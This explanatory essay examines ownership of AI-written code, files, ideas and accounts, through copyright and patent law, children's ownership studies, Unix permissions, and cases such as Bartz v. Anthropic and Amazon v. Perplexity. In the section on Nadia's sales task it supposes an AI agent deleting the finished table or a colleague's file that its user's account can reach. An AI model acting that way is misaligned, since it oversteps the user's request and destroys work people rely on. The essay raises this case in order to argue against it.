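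People can feel less ownership of code without feeling less responsible for it. *It Is Not My Code Anymore* (2026) points out that "my code" can refer to code that a person wrote, inherited, maintains or has to repair. It describes a study by Seo, Deldari and Mentis in which 30 participants felt less that code was theirs as AI contributed more to it, while their willingness to answer for it in live systems stayed fairly stable.

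That willingness may not help much if they don't know the code. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) surveyed students whose AI agents had written both the specification and the code. The median student read 30% of the generated code before committing it. About half (52%) felt responsible for its defects, but six of those 17 students could not have changed the code without the agent. One student described their own role as the engineer's and the AI's as the bricklayer's. But someone who can't understand the code is poorly placed to fix it, even if everyone agrees that it belongs to them.

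### American copyright after Thaler v. Perlmutter

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built a system he called the Creativity Machine and tried to register copyright in a picture it produced, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". According to Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, But One Thing Is Cert-ain*, Thaler listed the machine as the sole author on his application and himself only as the owner of the copyright. The Copyright Office refused. In 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal, as Bomboy (2026) recounts in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*.

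The Copyright Act does not define "author", according to Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, but the appeals court held that an author must be human. A company can still be the legal author of an employee's work, because a human created it. By Thaler's own account, no human made his picture, so there was no copyright for him to own.

The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's case on 2 March 2026. Hicks Johnson's *The Supreme Court Declines to Answer AI’s Authorship Question* notes that this was not a ruling on the merits, and Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) adds that the Court could still consider human authorship in another case. For now, work that an AI system creates entirely on its own cannot be copyrighted in the United States. The case did not settle how much a person must contribute to get copyright when she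 prompts, selects and edits, as most people in the postcard and code studies did.

The lack of copyright doesn't make a file free for anyone to take or delete. If a company keeps an AI-written report on its server, a visitor who lawfully obtains the text may be able to republish it, but has no right to log in and erase the company's copy.

### Whether an agent may delete what it created

Suppose Nadia asks an AI agent, a language model that can use tools such as a command line, to clean up a year of sales records and produce a table for her accountant. The agent writes a short script, saves the half-finished data in a temporary file, then saves the finished table. Since the agent created all three files, may it delete them?

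According to the argument from creation, the agent may delete the files from Nadia's task because it made them. None of them existed before the task, so deleting them destroys nobody's earlier work and leaves the folder as Nadia had it. People throw away their own scrap paper without asking. The argument is plausible for the script and the temporary file, but it would also allow the agent to delete the finished table, which the agent made and which is the only thing Nadia asked for.

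The agent issued the commands that made the files, but Nadia has the stronger claim to them. She had the idea and directed the work, and she or her employer pays for the agent. Similarly, writing the customer guide didn't give Tom the right to erase it from the company's drive, and the agent's claim is weaker than his, since he can at least own property. Programmers who work with agents tend to agree. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) reports that all four practitioners it examined keep ownership of the outcome with the human. One of them, Ronacher, writes that AI doesn't own the code and that he treats every line as his responsibility. They are concerned with who answers for faulty code, but a person who has to answer for files has a good claim to decide which ones to keep.

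Nadia can own all the files without the agent having to ask her about every temporary one. Asking a guest to cook dinner in your kitchen normally includes permission to clear up, so he may throw away the potato peelings although you bought the potatoes. Nadia's request likewise lets the agent remove scraps that nobody needs, but it plainly doesn't cover removing the table. This answers a possible objection from a defender of the argument from creation, that if everything belongs to Nadia, the agent will have to ask her so often that she might as well do the job herself.

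Checking authorization rather than authorship also gives better answers when circumstances change. Nadia might open the temporary file while the agent is working and add notes about some doubtful refunds. The agent still created the file, but deleting it would now destroy her notes. Or the agent might save its table under an older file's name, replacing that file while appearing to create a new one. Creator records may not help, because an agent often works through its user's account, and both Nadia's files and the agent's would then carry her name.

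Creation is still useful evidence here. If the agent has kept a reliable list of the files it made during the task, it knows that they contained nobody's work when it made them, and it can probably recreate the temporary file with the script. It then needs to check whether anyone has since changed the file or started using it, and whether deleting it is part of Nadia's request.

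## Ideas and intellectual property

Priya suggested the customer guide that Tom wrote, but she has no copyright in it because copyright does not protect ideas. Still, if Tom told his manager that the guide was his idea, most people would say he had stolen Priya's idea, even though she would still have it. People, including young children, readily say who owns an idea, which is surprising because ideas are even easier to copy than files, and someone who has heard one can't give it back.

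### Children's judgments about ideas

Shaw, Li and Olson (2012), in *Children Apply Principles of Physical Ownership to Ideas*, tested whether children aged six to eight decide who owns an idea by the cues they use for objects. Studies 1a and 1b concerned first possession. In one story, as described on Jotwell, a website where law professors review new scholarship, Steven has been trying without success to think of a song about a dragon. Zack sees this and comes up with one. Children tended to say that the song belonged to Zack, so having the idea counted for more than having pursued it. When one character stole an idea from another, the children said that it still belonged to the person who first thought of it.

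In Study 2, the children tended to think that an idea belonged to whoever could restrict other people's access to it. Study 3 repeated these findings with different types of ideas. In Study 4, the children did not treat a common word as something a person could own, which suggests that they were not simply naming an owner whenever an adult asked for one.

A reader who commented on the Jotwell review was not convinced, because the question "Who owns the song?" already implies that someone does. The reader also took Study 4 to suggest that many children named an owner even for a word. Both descriptions could be accurate if most children rejected the idea of owning a word but a sizeable minority did not.

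The dragon story also can't separate first possession from creation, since Zack both made up the song and was the first to have it. One person can own a lump of clay and another can shape it, but the first person to have an idea is nearly always the person who created it.

Children of this age therefore give similar answers about ideas and objects, but they may not have carried a rule over from toys to songs. They could have learned about ideas separately, for instance from classmates who complained about copying. The theft stories show that they don't think stealing an idea transfers ownership, but leave open whether they think a gift or a sale would. It is also unclear whether they would apply the same cues to a file, which is a particular copy and can belong to someone other than the person who thought up its contents.

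Yale Alumni Magazine's *Whose idea was that, anyway?* describes a study by Li, Shaw and Olson that separated having an idea from doing the work. About 60 children, half aged four and half aged six, each helped to make two pictures. Each child told an adult how to carry out the child's idea for one picture and carried out the adult's idea for the other. Almost seven in ten children in both age groups wanted to take home the picture based on their own idea. Some may have preferred it because the adult's work looked better.

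The children also judged whether pictures made by other children should go home with the child who had the idea or the child who did the drawing. Four-year-olds were evenly split, while six-year-olds chose the child with the idea by nine to one. Olson avoided saying which age group was right. Copyright law would normally favour the child who did the drawing, so the six-year-olds were further from the law than the four-year-olds.

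### Copycats, property and credit

Olson and Shaw's *'No fair, copycat!'* (2011) measured how people feel about people who copy. Participants heard stories or watched puppet videos about an art class, in which two characters each thought of their own drawing or one copied the other. Adults and children aged seven, nine and eleven liked a copycat less than someone who made an original drawing. They also liked the copycat less than someone who drew an identical picture by chance, so they objected to the copying, not just the resemblance.

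Children aged five and six also rated copycats worse than characters with their own ideas, but children aged three and four did not. The younger children had understood the rating scale, because they gave bad ratings to characters who stole physical things (Jarrett, 2010, *By what age do children recognise that plagiarism is wrong?*). Perhaps they did not yet understand that a person can have an original idea, or they understood this but saw nothing wrong with taking one.

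Nancekivell, Millar and colleagues, in *Ownership rights*, cite the copycat study, among others, as evidence that children extend ownership rights to ideas from the age of five or six. But a child can dislike a copycat for seeking unearned praise, without thinking that the copycat took something that belonged to someone else.

Shaw and Olson's *Whose idea is it anyway?* (2014) supports this second explanation. Children aged six to nine thought it acceptable to retell someone else's story if the reteller credited the source, but not if the reteller claimed the credit. With objects, giving credit makes no such difference, since taking a neighbour's bicycle is still wrong if the taker tells everyone whose it is. Children from about six also think badly of someone who falsely blames another person for a bad idea, which damages that person's reputation but takes none of their property.

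Silver and Shaw argue in *No Harm, Still Foul* that people dislike plagiarists because of concerns about reputation, not property or harm. Their argument fits the case of a man who tells a joke he read on an unsigned postcard and says he made it up. Nobody loses money or recognition they could have claimed, but his friends might think less of him if they found out.

Other evidence supports the view that people treat ideas as property. The children in Shaw, Li and Olson's study named owners even in stories where nobody was claiming false credit, and they based their answers on who had the power to restrict access. In Mandel, Fast and Olson's *Intellectual Property Law's Plagiarism Fallacy* (2015), 50 American adults explained in their own words what makes copying someone's creative work unacceptable. The most common reason was the financial effect on the copier or the creator (40%), followed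 by failure to acknowledge the creator (28%).

The credit experiment also doesn't rule out property, because children may think that a story belongs to its author but that retelling it does her no harm as long as she gets the credit. To separate the two explanations, an experiment could have the author forbid anyone to retell her story, and then have a friend retell it with full credit. Children should object if they think that the author owns the story and controls its use, but not if they care only about reputation.

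Jarrett raises the possibility that children pick up their dislike of copying from school rules. Olson and others compared children in the United States, Mexico and China, which had very different histories of intellectual property law (China passed its first patent law in 1984). According to the University of Washington's *No one likes a copycat, no matter where you live* (2014), children in all three countries thought by age five or six that being a copycat was bad. National law is therefore an unlikely source of the dislike, but school rules remain a possible one, since teachers in all three countries may tell pupils not to copy.

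Research in this area is still limited. Nancekivell and colleagues (2026) count three studies of how children think about ideas in their summary of earlier work, and Olson and Shaw worked on all three.

### What intellectual property law protects

Intellectual property is a family of legal rights over things such as texts, inventions and brand names.

- Copyright gives the author of an original work, such as a novel, a song or a computer program, the right to stop others from copying it.
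- A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, normally until 20 years after the application, in return for publishing how it works.
- A trademark is a sign, such as a name or logo, that shows which business goods come from, and its owner can stop others from using a confusingly similar one.
- A trade secret is valuable information that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and the law forbids others to get it by improper means but not to work it out for themselves.

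Copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself. Anyone may write a novel about a boy at a school for wizards, but copying another author's chapters requires permission or a legal exception. Steven wanted a song about a dragon, and Zack was free to use that idea, but Zack's copyright covers only his own words and tune. The boundary is often hard to draw. "Two lovers from feuding families" is an idea, but a detailed plot can be expression even if a second author changes every sentence.

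Patent law also bars patents on abstract ideas, but it treats independent work differently from copyright law. If two photographers who have never met take nearly identical pictures of a bridge, each has copyright in her own picture, because neither copied. But when two engineers independently invent the same valve, the one who patents it can generally stop the other from selling it. In the copycat study, the people who forgave an identical drawing made by chance gave a judgment consistent with the copyright rule.

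### Is copying acceptable if the copier gives credit?

Many people seem to think that naming the author makes copying acceptable. Fast, Olson and Mandel (2017) report in *Intuitive intellectual property law* that, in January 2017, more than six million YouTube videos carried a notice such as "no copyright infringement intended". Uploaders often named the source of the music or film they had used. Under American law, naming the source generally provides no defence, and it can make matters worse because it may help to show that the copier knew the work was someone else's.

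Mandel and colleagues use the term "plagiarism fallacy" for the belief that intellectual property law exists to prevent plagiarism. They asked 116 American adults to rank four possible reasons for such laws. Preventing plagiarism was ranked first by 37%, encouraging people to create things by 26%, creators' natural right to what they make by 26%, and supporting self-expression by 11%. American courts and most legal scholars say the main reason is to encourage creation, and American law gives creators almost no right to be credited for their work.

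In a larger experiment, 443 American adults each read three stories about copying. The stories covered books, music, painting, medicine, electronics and software, and the copier took only an idea, some of the expression, or the complete product. In the music stories, a band has recorded the first song to mix upbeat reggae and jazz. The copier writes a different song in that style, records a slower version with the same chorus, or emails the original recording to several people.

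Half of the participants said what the law should allow, and the other half said what they thought it did allow. Most of the first group accepted copying an idea in all six fields, as the law does. They were also more lenient than the law. Overall, 52% would allow copying some of the expression, and 37% the complete product.

Mandel and colleagues then asked whether it mattered if the copier gave credit or had permission. The table shows, for three of the fields, the percentage of people who thought the law should allow the copying.

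| What the copier took | No credit or permission | With credit | With permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some of a book's expression | 20% | 58% | 80% |
| A complete book | 44% | 51% | 93% |
| Some of a song's expression | 53% | 69% | 98% |
| A complete song | 59% | 74% | 100% |
| Some of a software product's expression | 22% | 39% | 85% |
| A complete software product | 24% | 46% | 95% |

Each row represents only about 40 people, so small differences mean little. Even so, credit raised the percentage in every row. Across all the fields, 62% would allow copying expression or a complete product if the copier gave credit. Most people still opposed such copying for software, possibly because the participants, whom the researchers recruited online, included an unusual number of programmers.

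Fast and colleagues repeated the test with 506 adults chosen to resemble the American population more closely. Preventing plagiarism was again the most common choice, at 39%. When the copier gave credit, the percentage who would allow copying rose from 49% to 67% for music, 58% to 73% for painting, 48% to 66% for medicine, and 50% to 62% for engineering. The study reused the stories from the earlier research, so the close agreement between the results may depend partly on those stories.

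"Fallacy" is too strong for some of these results. Both rankings asked people which reasons they agreed with or found most important, and a person can think the law should prevent plagiarism while knowing it has other aims. Fast and colleagues also told people to judge the stories by their own opinion, regardless of the law. Someone who would excuse a copier for giving credit may therefore disagree with the law rather than misunderstand it. Several European countries give authors a right to be named, though a copier there still normally needs permission.

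Giving credit also stood out less than the theory suggests. The 443 participants rated whether copying was allowed, from 1 (definitely not) to 6 (definitely). Their average rating was 3.6 with no mitigating circumstances. It rose to 4.2 if the copier gave credit, 4.3 if the copying was for education, 4.1 if the copier earned nothing from it, and 5.4 if the creator gave permission. People therefore seem to treat credit as one excuse among several, and the creator's consent as more important than any of them.

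Ignorance of the law still plays a part. Participants in a study by Fast and colleagues correctly answered an average of 3.3 out of ten multiple-choice questions about intellectual property law, when guessing would have produced 2.5. They favoured stronger intellectual property laws in general, but about half would allow the unlawful copying described in the study's stories. People's general views on these laws are therefore a poor guide to how they judge a particular case.

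### Where everyday judgments go wrong

Everyday sentences such as "he stole my idea" and "at least give her credit" reflect a real social rule, but a person or a language model that learned about ownership from them could get the law wrong in both directions. A scientist who uses a colleague's unpublished idea without naming her may lose his reputation without infringing any copyright, while a fan who uploads a complete film and names the director has probably infringed the studio's copyright.

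Everyday talk is equally misleading about independent work. "I thought of it myself" is a good answer to a charge of copying and a defence in copyright law, but it is not a defence in patent law. In one of Mandel and colleagues' stories, an engineer hears about a patented chip that can drive a car and designs his own chip that does the same. About 62% of people would allow this, and Mandel and colleagues treat it as copying an idea, which the law permits. But whether the chip infringes the patent would depend on the patent's claims, the numbered statements that define what it covers. If the chip falls within them, it infringes even though the engineer designed it independently.

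### Reusing open-source code

Suppose Nina finds a function in a public code repository and copies it into a program that her company sells. She adds a comment naming the programmer who wrote it. By everyday standards she has behaved well, since she gave credit and the programmer had put the code where anyone could read it.

Whether she acted lawfully depends on the licence. The MIT License, a short, popular open-source licence, lets her copy, change and sell the code if she keeps the copyright notice and the text of the licence. Her comment alone doesn't meet that condition, but she could easily add what is missing. Under the GNU General Public License (GPL), if her company distributes a program that incorporates the function, it generally has to offer the program's source code under the same licence, even if it names the programmer in every file.

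If the repository has no licence, the programmer normally keeps the right to decide who may copy the code. Nina would need his permission or a legal exception to copy it, even though she can read it. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court held that someone who ignores the conditions of an open-source licence can be liable for copyright infringement, not only for breach of contract. The survey participants were close to the law here, because most would allow copying software with permission but not with credit alone. They could still be mistaken if they took "open source" to mean unconditional permission.

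### Paraphrasing an article

Leo reads a newspaper's investigation into why a city's buses run late. He writes up the findings in his own words and order, and doesn't mention the newspaper. Many readers would call this plagiarism, and an editor might fire him for it. But he probably hasn't infringed copyright, because copyright doesn't protect facts or ideas, however much work it took to find them.

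Now suppose Leo goes through the article sentence by sentence, replaces some of the words with synonyms, and credits the reporter at the top. He may well have infringed copyright, which can cover the selection and arrangement of material as well as the exact words. But 58% of the people who read the comparable story about a book would allow copying some of its expression with credit. By the everyday standard, this version is therefore more acceptable than the earlier one, which was wrong by that standard but legal.

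### Training a model on a purchased book

Suppose a company buys a printed novel, scans it and trains a language model on the text. The everyday standard does not clearly settle this case. The company paid for the book and the author has lost nothing she had, but the company hopes to make money, did not ask her, and will not name her when the model writes a story.

If the company owns a printed book, it can lend, resell or burn it, but it has no general right to copy it. In the United States, the company would probably rely on fair use, a defence that allows copying without permission in some circumstances. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the market for it, and no factor is decisive alone.

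In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and thrown away the originals. It had also downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco ruled that training the models was fair use, calling it "exceedingly transformative". The authors had not claimed that Claude gave users copies of their books. He also ruled that scanning the purchased books was fair use, because each digital copy replaced a printed one that Anthropic had bought, and the company did not share the digital copies.

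He ruled differently on the pirated books, which Anthropic had kept in a permanent general library, including some it might never use for training. He held that later training did not excuse how Anthropic had acquired them. Later that year, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over these books, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works. A pirated file of a novel may contain the same words as a scan of a purchased copy, so the text alone would not show which one Anthropic was entitled to keep.

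Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, another case about books from pirate libraries, but his reasoning differed. He thought the downloading had to be judged in light of its ultimate purpose, which was training. He ruled for Meta largely because the 13 authors who sued had offered too little evidence of harm to their market, and he wrote that training on protected works without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances. He was particularly concerned that a model could flood the market with competing works, an argument that Alsup had given little weight.

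European courts have since considered whether a trained model can contain a copy of a work. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright in the lyrics of nine German songs, because its models had memorised and could reproduce them. A week earlier, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image model was not an "infringing copy" of the photographs used to train it, because it did not store them. The two courts applied different laws to different kinds of model. A company that had lawfully bought and scanned a book in the United States might therefore still face a claim in Germany if its model could reproduce the book's text.

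## Control: permissions, shared links and accounts

Someone who decides who may borrow a bicycle is probably its owner, and four-year-olds already judge ownership this way. Controlling a file or an account can mean that the system lets someone use it, that she has permission to use it, or that she is entitled to decide who else may use it. Only the last is characteristic of owners, so having control of a file or an account doesn't necessarily mean that she owns it.

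An IT technician might be able to open every mailbox on her company's server but be allowed to open one only when its user has reported a fault. The company's managers decide who else may read an employee's mail, but even they don't own it. They decide on the company's behalf, as a letting agent chooses tenants for somebody else's flat.

### File permissions on a shared computer

Nadia, whose AI agent cleaned up her sales records, keeps them in a folder called "sales" on her company's Linux computer. Linux is one of the Unix family of operating systems, which all control access to files in much the same way. A shortened listing of the folder and its contents might look like this:

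```
drwxrwxr-x  nadia  finance  Oct 5 15:20  sales
-rw-r-----  nadia  finance  Oct 1 09:14  sales_2025.csv
-rw-------  nadia  finance  Oct 2 17:40  refund_notes.txt
-rw-rw-r--  carl   finance  Oct 3 11:05  targets.txt
-rw-r--r--  nadia  finance  Oct 5 15:02  clean.py
-rw-r--r--  nadia  finance  Oct 5 15:20  table.csv
```

Each line gives the owner, the group, the time of the last change and the name. The first character shows whether the line describes a folder (d) or an ordinary file (-). The next nine characters, called mode bits, show the permissions of the owner, the group's members and everyone else, in that order, with three characters for each. The letter r means permission to read the file, w to write to it and x to run it as a program, and a dash means that the permission is missing. For a folder, w and x together let a person add and remove files.

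Nadia can therefore read and change the sales records, other members of the finance group can only read them, and nobody else can open them. Only she can read her notes on refunds. Her colleague Carl owns the targets file, but Nadia can edit it because she is in the finance group too.

Only a file's owner or an administrator can change its mode bits. If Nadia removed her own permission to read the refund notes, she could no longer open them, but she could restore that permission. The owner field therefore shows whose account can set the rules for a file, which is closer to ownership than being able to read it. But an administrator can replace "nadia" with "carl" in that field without anyone selling or giving anything away, and the sales records probably belong to the company either way.

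When someone tries to delete a file, Linux normally checks their rights over the folder, not the file. This is because a folder is in effect a list of names, and deleting a file removes its name from the list. Carl can't read Nadia's refund notes, but he can delete them because the finance group can write to the folder. If only an administrator could write to the folder, Nadia could erase everything in her file but could not delete the file itself.

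Administrators can tighten this rule by setting a folder's "sticky bit", as they normally do for the folder where all users keep temporary files. Only the file's owner, the folder's owner or an administrator can then delete a file there. The standard command for deleting files also asks for confirmation when the person typing it can't write to the file. But Carl can answer yes, and the command generally doesn't ask when a script runs it.

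Carl can delete the notes as a side effect of a setting that lets the team add files to the folder. Perhaps nobody at the company ever considered whether he should be able to. The word "permissions" is misleading here because the mode bits determine only what Carl is able to do. Permission to delete the notes would have to come from Nadia or her manager.

### Why the agent's files carry Nadia's name

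Nadia's agent wrote clean.py and table.csv, but the listing shows "nadia" as the owner of both because the agent ran under her account. The owner field is the same for the table the agent wrote and the refund notes Nadia typed.

The dates help a little, since the agent ran on the afternoon of 5 October. But Nadia might have saved a file of her own that afternoon, and the listing shows when a file last changed, not when it was created. The agent can also do anything her account can do, so it could delete Carl's targets file, although Nadia may have no right to tell it to.

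An administrator could instead give the agent a separate account, perhaps called "sales-agent". The agent's files would then stand out in the listing, and the administrator could stop it from changing Nadia's files. But if Nadia later typed notes into one of the agent's files, the field would usually still show "sales-agent".

### Access lists and links

Many systems also let people attach an access list to a file, setting out what each named account can do with the file. The list for an online document might include Nadia as owner, Carl as editor, and Nadia's accountant, Ines, as viewer. The service checks which account is logged in and looks for it on the list.

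If Nadia chooses "anyone with the link", the service no longer checks who is opening the document. The link contains a string of characters too long to guess, and it works like a cinema ticket in that anyone who has it can get in, except that Ines can forward it and still use it herself. Nadia can't shut out one person who has the link without disabling it for everybody, whereas she could remove a single name from an access list. She may not know whom to shut out, because the document's history may show people who haven't logged in only as anonymous visitors.

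Suppose Nadia's link allows editing, and Ines forwards it to a trainee, Joel. His access shows that someone with the link passed it on and that the document's settings let him change the text, but not that Nadia knows about him or that Ines owns the document. On some services, editors can by default invite other people, so being able to share a document doesn't show who owns it either.

An edit link is some evidence that Nadia wanted people to edit, since she could have chosen a read-only link, and Joel would probably be right to correct an obvious typing error. That evidence is weaker if she chose "edit" only so that nobody would have to ask her for access later. The message that came with the link is usually a better guide. If Nadia asked Ines to check the March totals, Joel has a reason to correct a March total, but no reason to delete the April figures.

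### Territory in shared documents

People who share a document often recognise boundaries that its settings do not enforce. In *Expressing Territoriality in Collaborative Activity*, Thom-Santelli (2009) defines territoriality as expressing ownership of an object, typically by marking, controlling and defending it. Leaving a coat on one's usual library table is an example of marking.

Some Wikipedia editors assert control over articles, even though almost anyone can edit most articles and the site's norms warn people against treating them as their own. Thom-Santelli, Cosley and Gay (2009), in *What's mine is mine*, found about 1,100 articles with a "Maintained" notice on their discussion pages, which told other users that someone was looking after the article. They interviewed 15 editors who used the notice, for about an hour each. These editors used Wikipedia's existing features to communicate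 ownership, mark boundaries and assert control, for the sake of the articles' quality.

The notice gave them no special power over an article and no right to reject other people's changes. Thom-Santelli and colleagues argue that territorial behaviour can be valuable, for instance in retaining expertise, but may also discourage newcomers. The study doesn't show how common such behaviour is, because it covered only 15 people, all of whom had chosen to use the notice, when the English Wikipedia already had more than two million articles.

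Expertise may strengthen feelings of ownership. Thom-Santelli, Cosley and Gay (2010) asked novices and experts to label part of a museum's collection in a shared mobile system. The experts expressed more ownership of their contributions and were more likely to judge other people's negatively. Some of those negative judgments may have been accurate, since experts are better able to notice wrong labels.

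Academic co-authors also divide up territory. Larsen-Ledet and Korsgaard (2019), in *Territorial Functioning in Collaborative Writing*, interviewed 32 university researchers and students about texts they had written with others, covering 18 projects, and examined the revision histories of some documents. *Understanding and Supporting Collaborative Academic Writing as a Fragmented Process* (Larsen-Ledet, 2019) describes territorial behaviour that appeared as co-authors dividing the work into parts. Convenience could produce the same pattern, because two people can't easily write one paragraph at once. But interviewees were also asked how they edited their co-authors' text and coped with changes to their own, so Larsen-Ledet did not have to rely on the pattern alone.

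Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek (2025), in *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents*, built a text editor in which teams could create AI agents, describe each one in a profile and ask it for comments on the text. Everyone on a team had the same permission to see, use and edit every agent. Thirty people in 14 groups used the editor for a week on their own writing projects.

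All but two groups said agents and tasks belonged to the people who created them. Participants used each other's agents freely but avoided changing their profiles. One participant did not want to come back and find that a colleague had altered an agent without telling them. Another said of a partner's agents, "I considered his agents to be him." Even a group that regarded its agents as shared wanted the software to give an agent's owner some special rights.

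They treated the agents' output differently, accepting or rejecting suggestions regardless of who had created the agent or asked it for help. They accepted 88 suggestions that answered their own comments, after about two minutes on average, and 48 that answered someone else's, after about an hour. The longer delay may not reflect reluctance, because people in many groups worked at different times and a few very long gaps raised the average.

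In both the Wikipedia study and the agent study, people felt that a thing belonged to whoever had made it or looked after it, even though many others could edit it. These feelings don't establish who was entitled to make decisions about it. A Wikipedia editor who ignored a "Maintained" notice might have done nothing wrong, but a co-author who rewrote a colleague's agent would have broken a rule that most of the co-author groups seemed to accept.

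### Who has a claim to an account

An account is harder to assign to one owner than a file, because it combines a username, an agreement with a platform, a record on the platform's computers and the content that has built up in it. An email account, for example, may contain messages from hundreds of people.

Several parties can each have a good claim to part of an account without having a claim to the rest. The named user depends on the account and usually agreed to the platform's terms. An employer may have set it up and paid for it. The platform runs it and can close it under those terms. People who wrote to the user care who reads their messages and usually keep the copyright in them.

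Suppose Ruth is travelling and gives her flatmate Sam her email password so that he can print a ticket. When he logs in, the email service treats him as Ruth, although a correct password shows only that the person entering it knows it. He could read ten years of her emails, write to her bank in her name, or change the password and lock her out.

Ruth has given Sam permission only to print the ticket. Even for that, her permission may not be enough, because a platform's terms may forbid customers to share their passwords, and the friends whose letters are in the mailbox never agreed to let Sam see them. Some services let a user invite a second person to log in under their own name, which at least keeps the two people's actions separate in the records. A separate account would do the same for Nadia's agent.

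Work accounts raise the same problem when someone leaves. A dismissed employee normally loses permission to use her work account, even if the company forgets to disable her password. A colleague can't restore that permission. *United States v. Nosal* (2016), a case in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, concerned David Nosal, who had left the recruitment firm Korn/Ferry to start a competitor. The firm had withdrawn access from him and from two former colleagues who were helping him. The two colleagues then got into its database with the login of his former assistant, who still worked there and had agreed to it.

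The court upheld Nosal's conviction for computer fraud because only the firm could authorize the helpers. Judge Stephen Reinhardt dissented, fearing that this reasoning could make criminals of ordinary people who share passwords. Ruth's case differs from Nosal's because the account is her own and the email company has not told Sam to stay out.

An account that an employee opens in her own name can be hers even if it helps her employer. Linda Eagle had a LinkedIn profile, and colleagues at Edcomm, the training company she had helped to found, knew her password. After Edcomm dismissed her in 2011, it changed the password, which gave it complete control of the profile for a time. It put her successor's name and photograph on the profile but left Eagle's honours there. In *Eagle v. Morgan* (2013), a federal court in Pennsylvania held that the company had misused her name and identity but awarded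 no damages because she had not proved her losses.

### When the user has died

A German case brought nearly all the possible claimants into conflict. In 2012 an underground train in Berlin killed a 15-year-old girl, and her parents hoped her Facebook messages would show whether her death was suicide. Her mother had the password, but Facebook had turned the profile into a memorial page, which nobody can log into. In 2017 an appeals court ruled for Facebook because the people who had exchanged messages with the girl were entitled to confidentiality.

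Germany's Federal Court of Justice reversed that decision in 2018. It held that the girl's contract with Facebook passed to her heirs, just as letters and diaries do. It reasoned that a person who sends a message to an account can't be certain who will read it there. Facebook then gave the parents a USB stick with a PDF of the account's contents, which ran to more than 14,000 pages. In 2020 the court ruled that this copy was not enough and that the parents were entitled to look around the account itself as their daughter could have done, though not to use it actively.

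Most American states give more weight to the dead user's own instructions. Under a model law they have adopted, a choice the user made through a platform's own tool, such as naming someone to receive her data, overrides her will. Her executor generally can't demand the contents of her emails if she never consented to their disclosure, but may be able to get a list of the senders and dates. A relative who knows the password could read everything, including what the platform could legally withhold from the executor.

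### Amazon v. Perplexity

A living customer can give someone access to her account even if the platform objects. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, nobody disputes whose shopping account it is, but the customer has allowed an AI agent to use it and Amazon objects.

In 2025, the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser that runs on the customer's computer. Its optional agent, the Assistant, can log into her accounts and place orders. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, describes how the Assistant shops. If the customer asks for running shoes, for example, it takes screenshots of the Amazon page in her browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

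Amazon told Perplexity before and after the release that Perplexity's agents were not allowed to use the store. It also wanted the Assistant to identify itself in the user-agent string, a short label that a browser sends to each website. Perplexity refused to add this identification, which would have let Amazon block the Assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025), Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping for a real person.

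On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order to stop the conduct at issue while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering password-protected accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's authorization. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) describes a central question as whether the user's consent was enough or the website operator's terms controlled, and at that stage Chesney sided with Amazon.

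On appeal, Perplexity argued that it had never entered Amazon's computers, because Amazon sent its pages to the customer's machine and Perplexity saw only screenshots from that machine. It compared the Assistant to the Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at checkout. It also said that any intention behind the purchase was the customer's.

Amazon replied that Safari doesn't decide what to click, whereas the Assistant acts autonomously under instructions from Perplexity's servers, so Perplexity is responsible for what the Assistant does. Amazon relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), about a company that displayed people's contacts from several social networks on one page. With users' consent, Power Ventures also had messages sent to their Facebook friends. The Ninth Circuit compared the users' consent to letting a friend log on to an email account,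 but held Power Ventures liable for continuing after Facebook told it to stop.

The judges in that case imagined a woman lending a friend the key to her safe deposit box. If he turns up at the bank with a shotgun and the bank bans him, her permission to open the box doesn't entitle him to go back in. The comparison helps Amazon because the bank owns the building, even though the woman owns the jewellery in the box. It helps Amazon less if the Assistant is more like the key, a tool the customer uses, than like the friend.

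The Ninth Circuit took roughly that view on 4 August 2026, when it cancelled the injunction. The federal computer-fraud law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization. Smith reasoned that the word refers to a person, that the Assistant is a tool, and that the customer is the one using it to access Amazon's computers. He distinguished *Power Ventures* partly because the court in that case had assumed, without discussion, that the company had accessed Facebook. He added that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

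The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* calls the decision the first federal appeals ruling on whether AI agents acting for users can legally access online platforms. But the judges concluded that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, so they did not have to decide whether a customer's permission outweighs a platform's refusal. They limited the ruling to the evidence before them and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

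Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Later that month, Amazon began enforcing its terms against another agent, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people who sent Muse to the store saw a popup saying that an unauthorized agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

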